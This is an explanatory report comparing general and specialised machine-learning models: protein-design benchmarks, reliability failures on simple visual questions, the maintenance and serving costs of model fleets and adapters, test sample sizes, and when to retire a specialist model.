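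General models have won some comparisons in protein design, a field that used to rely mostly on specialised models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) describes how general models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists several computer tests against specialised models. GPT-6.2 succeeded in 93% of cases at predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein, compared with 50% for DiffDock-L. OpenAI's success rate at designing proteins with a given overall fold was 18.9%, compared with 17.1% for Proteina.

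An internal OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time at designing a protein around a fixed part, compared with 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion. But GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). OpenAI also warned that its models may have memorised some of the benchmark answers and are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence.

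The laboratory results are more mixed. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. More than half of these successes were for one target, and another target had only one. 凤凰网科技 compares the overall rate with the 19% reported in the original RFdiffusion paper, though the two figures come from separate experiments. Because the specialised models contributed to the result, it doesn't show how well GPT-6.2 would have done alone.

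The models did much better when they redesigned existing antibodies. Of 182 new versions of the target-binding parts of small antibodies, 70% bound the target. Of 272 redesigned fragments of medical antibodies, 66% still worked. This is probably an easier task, because the starting protein already binds.

General models can also run the specialised tools themselves. In an experiment by Anthropic, two Claude models researched 16 protein targets, installed open-source design programs, ran them and ranked the results. Outside laboratories made and tested the designs, and 354 of 1,320 (27%) attached to their targets. Among the designs that Claude had ranked first, 49% attached. People made none of the design decisions, but domain experts still contributed by writing the working knowledge of such a project into the prompt.

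The research organisation Biohub reported in May 2026 that 36–88% of the small proteins designed with its specialised model attached to their targets, depending on the target. The targets and test conditions differed, so these percentages can't be used to rank the three approaches. The results do show that specialised protein models remain useful, and that a general model can choose and operate them, which would otherwise require an expert or a router.

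### Failures that are not about rare topics

Some of the failures that remain in the strongest general models have little to do with rare subjects. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

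The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. For a stricter measure, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 answers in a row. If a model got $c$ of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four answers picked from the six are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

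The score for a family is the product of this chance over its four variants. A model that is right five times out of six on one variant scores 33% on that variant, and so at most 33% on the family. The five best models averaged 85.8% over all families, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

If a model had a 97% chance of answering any question correctly, and its errors were independent, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The higher scores show that errors cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it only sometimes got wrong.

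The occasional errors are a reliability problem, because the model can clearly do the task. A team could reduce them by running the model several times and taking the most common answer, although this can't correct an answer that is wrong every time. If the model is right five times out of six and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 93% of the time. Running the model three times triples the computation but needs no specialist, new data or router.

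Many of the persistent errors concern perception. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, mainly misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were a recurring cause. An AI judge classified the errors, so the 73% figure is approximate, but a second judge gave the same cause in 84% of cases.

Mugs and keys are not rare, and more photographs of them might not help if the model can't separate overlapping objects. More reasoning helped little on visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on mathematical and symbolic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A better image encoder could help with every slice. Specialists built as adapters for the language part of the same model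 would still use the old encoder and be affected by its mistakes.

These failures would also be hard to group into a slice by topic. Among the top 12 models, 61–85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four variants. A specialist for counting objects would therefore mostly receive questions that the general model already answers correctly. However, different models often failed on the same variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same spatial question. That question had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three variants had 11 in total. It probably has some property that makes it hard for models, and inputs that share that property could form a slice nobody has named yet.

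A smaller group of errors, about 8% of wrong answers, does look like a long-tail problem. In these, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. It mistook a rare variation for the common pattern, much as a harvester in a field can be mistaken for a tractor.

The scores probably understate how reliable these models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. A single person was right 90.8% of the time on the 136 original questions from which the variants came. The models did worst on visual questions in the final test, whereas people did best on visual questions in a larger set of candidate questions.

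## The cost of maintaining many models

A specialised model that beats the general model at launch still needs maintenance for as long as it runs. In many production systems, maintaining and improving deployed models costs far more than building them, according to *Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019), a paper about Apple's system for managing models.

### What grows with each specialist

| Cost | What each specialist adds | What specialists can share |
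|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Training and test examples from its slice | Labelling tools and instructions |
| Training | One run at the start and one per update | Training code and a pretrained model |
| Serving | Memory, and idle capacity if few inputs arrive | Servers and a base model |
| Monitoring | Recent labelled inputs and someone to respond to alarms | Dashboards and scoring software |
| Version control | A record of its data, weights, settings and router threshold | The release system |
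| Staff | Someone who understands the slice | Engineers who run the platform |

A team that improves a general model on the same slices also needs labelled examples, monitoring and expert knowledge for each slice. Using separate models adds only the extra training runs, memory and versions.

The work of improving the models can grow faster than their number. If engineers tune each of $k$ new techniques separately for each of $n$ models, they need $n\times k$ rounds. *Template-Driven Machine Learning Standardization for Large Model Fleets* (Liu, Landy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta reduced this work for the hundreds of models behind its advertising. Six templates fix the models' architecture, features and training methods, while each model has its own data, prediction target and speed limits. Engineers test a technique on a small representative set of models, add it to a template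 if it works, and then build the other models from that template.

For $n$ models and $k$ techniques, tuning $t$ templates on $m$ representative models each takes about $t\,m\,k$ rounds, plus $n$ set-ups that each take much less work than a round of tuning. With 300 models and 20 techniques, tuning each model separately takes 6,000 rounds, while six templates with five representative models each take 600 rounds and 300 set-ups. A small team with only 20 models could tune each one separately in 400 rounds, so it would gain nothing from using six templates.

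Over 30 months, engineering time per model fell by 92% for each technique adopted. That figure covers work on individual models, so it apparently excludes time spent on the templates. Prediction error was also 0.77% lower on average than for the individually tuned models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to more careful testing than any single model's team could do.

Templates may still neglect rare slices. Meta accepts a technique if it improves a weighted average and makes at most 10% of the representative models noticeably worse. The weights can reflect traffic, so a little-used model could easily be one of those made worse.

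Meta couldn't replace all these models with one because they run on different hardware and have different time limits and data restrictions. It has merged models where it could, as with GrokNet. In describing Lattice, its architecture for advertising models, Meta says that having fewer models makes updates easier and that shared learning matters most where a model has little data.

### How one change causes problems elsewhere

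*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, describes two maintenance problems that get worse as a system gains components. The first is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns to use its inputs in combination, so changing one input can alter how it uses all the others. Changing settings or training data can have the same effect.

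Separate models limit the spread of such changes, but less so if the system combines their outputs. Suppose three models vote on 100 inputs and each gets a different 20 wrong. The majority is right every time. A team then improves one model so that it gets only 10 wrong, all of which a second model also gets wrong. The majority is now wrong on those 10, so improving one model has made the system worse.

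The second problem comes from models that correct other models. Suppose a general model predicts delivery times for an island that are 20 minutes too short, and a team trains a small model to add 20 minutes. If another team later fixes the general model, the island's predicted times will be 20 minutes too long until someone retrains the correction. When corrections build on other corrections, improving any one of them can make the whole system worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock. They suggest giving the original model inputs that distinguish the cases, or accepting the extra work of a separate model.

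An adapter's weights are useful only with the base model they were trained to modify. A team with 50 adapters that moves to a new base model will probably have to retrain and retest all 50. A specialist that is a complete copy of the model avoids this, but it doesn't gain from the new base model either.

Separate models can fail together if they share a component. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions put duplicate rows in the file that lists the input features for Cloudflare's bot detection model. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software allowed 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). The new file exceeded that limit, so the software crashed, and websites that relied on Cloudflare showed error pages for about three hours. Dividing the model by type of bot wouldn't have helped if the same database query had produced the feature file for every specialist model.

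### Watching slices in production

A general update to a shared model can make it fail on a rare kind of input, much as a Waymo software release did with school buses, while barely changing its overall accuracy.

Updating the general model doesn't change a separate specialist, but the two can become inconsistent. If a general driving model is updated to recognise a new road sign and the night-time specialist isn't, the car will respond differently to the sign after dark. Two specialists can also give conflicting answers to an input that both are meant to handle. Each may still do well on its own test set, so the team has to find these conflicts by running neighbouring specialists on the same borderline inputs.

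Cloudflare monitors slices of its traffic without building a separate model for each. It compares its model's scores with recent labelled traffic and filters the results by properties such as browser or network. To monitor another slice, it mostly needs to add a filter, provided the labelled traffic includes enough examples of that slice.

This monitoring soon showed that the model did badly on HTTP/3, a web protocol that was then rare and that its training had not covered. Cloudflare's hand-written rules were still catching bots that used HTTP/3. The model's next version was more than 3.5 times as accurate on this traffic, so the earlier one must have been right less than 29% of the time.

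On another occasion, an update caused the system to mistake more real visitors for bots. Accuracy dropped on home internet networks, where most visitors should be people, and it dropped in each group of data centres as the update arrived there. Engineers reversed the update before it reached most of the data centres. A gradual release therefore limits the damage from a bad update and helps to identify the cause.

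Apple's Overton handled important subsets of the data, called slices, within one shared model. Ré and colleagues report that production applications commonly have hundreds of these slices. One might contain only 0.1% of queries but matter because an advertisement features them. Engineers had previously changed the training objective by hand or built a separate model for each slice. With Overton, they tagged the examples in a slice, and the system used Slice-based Learning, a method Ré had helped develop, to add a small part for that slice to the shared model.

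On one slice of rare, complex queries, F1 rose by more than 50 points with the same training data. Four products using Overton made 40–82% fewer errors than the systems they replaced, but Overton also changed how teams labelled data and designed models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of slicing. Engineers still had to correct and add labels for each slice. Overton also didn't support model versions, which Ré and colleagues call a likely oversight.

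### Serving many adapters on one base model

Adapters greatly reduce the cost of serving each specialist. Adapter $i$ adds $B_iA_i$ to the base model's weights $W$, so the output for input $x$ is $Wx+B_iA_ix$. A server can compute $Wx$ for many requests together, even if they use different adapters, and then add $B_iA_ix$ for each request, which takes much less computation. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the number of requests completed per second.

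| Adapters | One base model plus adapters | A merged copy for each adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory |

Going from 5 adapters to 2,000 reduced throughput by only about 5%. The system keeps all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies only those used by current requests to the GPU. At two bytes per weight, a full copy of the model takes 14 GB, so five copies nearly fill the GPU. Each adapter in this test takes about 17 MB, so 2,000 take about 34 GB of main memory, compared with 28,000 GB for 2,000 full copies.

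Mainstream serving software can now do this too. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, reviewed 62 such systems and found that their reported speed gains can't be ranked. Across 27 papers, the name "vLLM" referred to at least five different comparison set-ups. The median main experiment used only 20 adapters, so results for thousands of adapters are less common than the field's claims might suggest.

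Adapter use also has a long tail. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes an unnamed company with more than 1,000 adapters. Five received over 70% of the requests, and the others averaged about 0.03% each. A dedicated server for each of the less-used adapters would be idle most of the time, so the company puts many of them on one server.

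Sharing a server can slow some specialised models down. When a small adapter shared a server with one 16 times its size, the time within which 95% of its responses began rose by 84%. Jaiswal and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping adapters of similar size and moving them as demand changed. They report that their system needs up to 50% fewer GPUs than other systems for the same response times. However, Kliukovkin points out that their production data contained only five adapters, and that they relabelled the requests to imitate 50 to 200 adapters.

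Using several adapters can also make a server repeat work. A server often saves the results of processing a long document for reuse, but results saved under one adapter are generally invalid under another. Three specialised models that read the same contract may therefore each have to process it from the beginning.

### How many tests a repair needs

Even when a specialist is cheap to serve, it can be hard to show that it works. To be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs from its slice, a team needs to test it on about 3,000 random examples from the slice and see no failures, by the rule of three. If the slice makes up 0.1% of traffic, the team has to search about three million inputs to find those examples.

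A good model can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 examples without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,700 examples.

Testing is one cost that can favour separate models. With 50 slices, a full set of tests needs 150,000 examples. A change to a shared model could affect all 50 slices, while an independent specialist that changes has to be retested only on the inputs it receives. The larger expense is finding labelled examples, which the team can reuse from one release to the next. But if the team keeps using the same examples to choose the best version, the results will become too optimistic and it will need new examples.

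Targeted sampling reduces the number of inputs that people have to check. Suppose a slicing function finds 90% of a slice's inputs, and 20% of the inputs it flags belong to the slice. A program still has to scan about 3.3 million inputs, but people need to check only 15,000 to find 3,000 genuine examples.

This assumes that the examples the function misses are like the ones it finds. If the model never fails on the 90% the function finds but fails on 5% of the rest, the test would show no failures even though the slice's true failure rate is 0.5%, five times the limit.

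Knowing where failures occur can reduce the number of examples needed much further. If the model can fail only in a known tenth of the slice, such as cyclists in heavy rain, it can fail on up to one in 100 of those inputs without the whole slice exceeding its limit. About 300 failure-free examples from that tenth are then enough. The calculation is wrong if the model can also fail on the other nine-tenths, so the team needs evidence about them too.

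Simulation can produce thousands of rare cases without searching real traffic. It is useful for finding failures and for comparing two versions of a model under identical conditions. But it can estimate the real failure rate only if the simulated cases have the same causes of failure as real ones, in realistic proportions. A simulated school bus would have exposed Waymo's fault only if the simulation had also reproduced whatever led the software to conclude that the car was blocking a priority vehicle. Real examples can help check a simulator, but 300 without a failure show only that the real rate is below about 1%.

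### When to merge or retire a specialist

A specialist is worth keeping while the harm it prevents exceeds its upkeep:

$$N\,g\,v>C$$

Here $N$ is the number of inputs the specialist receives each year, including those the router sends by mistake, and $g$ is the best available general model's error rate on those inputs minus the specialist's. $v$ is the average cost of an error, and $C$ is the specialist's yearly upkeep beyond what the team would spend on the slice anyway. The cost of building the specialist doesn't count, because the team can't recover it.

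Suppose a specialised model receives 10,000 inputs a year, each error costs $50 and the extra upkeep is $30,000 a year. To cover its upkeep, the model must prevent at least 600 errors a year, so its accuracy on these inputs must be at least 6 percentage points higher than the general model's. With a 10-point lead, it saves $50,000 in errors and is worth keeping. If a new general model narrows the lead to 4 points, the specialised model saves only $20,000, and the team should return its inputs to the general model.

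The team should repeat this comparison whenever it adopts a new general model. For a fair test, the team should first add the specialist's training data to the general model's, then test both models on the same held-out inputs. It should also check that the added data haven't worsened performance on other slices, as happened with the teddy-bear repair. If the general model passes, it can run in shadow mode before it replaces the specialist.

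If the specialist is still clearly better but uses too much memory, the team can try to compress it or combine its weights with those of other models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that combining weights can cause the models' abilities to interfere with each other. *UNITE* (2026) instead keeps a mixture of experts but stores the experts in compressed form. This cut the model's storage from 50.2 GB to 20.3 GB, and only one of 22 benchmark scores fell by more than 1.2 points.

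A team should retire a specialist without merging it if its inputs have almost stopped arriving, or if a simple rule now handles them. Sculley and colleagues recommend rewarding engineers for removing complexity as much as for improving accuracy, because otherwise few will volunteer for this work. The slicing function and test examples are easy to keep, and the team will need them if the slice returns. Pope describes a similar plan for Cloudflare's short-lived rules, in which a detection expires once it stops being useful, but the evidence behind it is kept in case the attacker returns.
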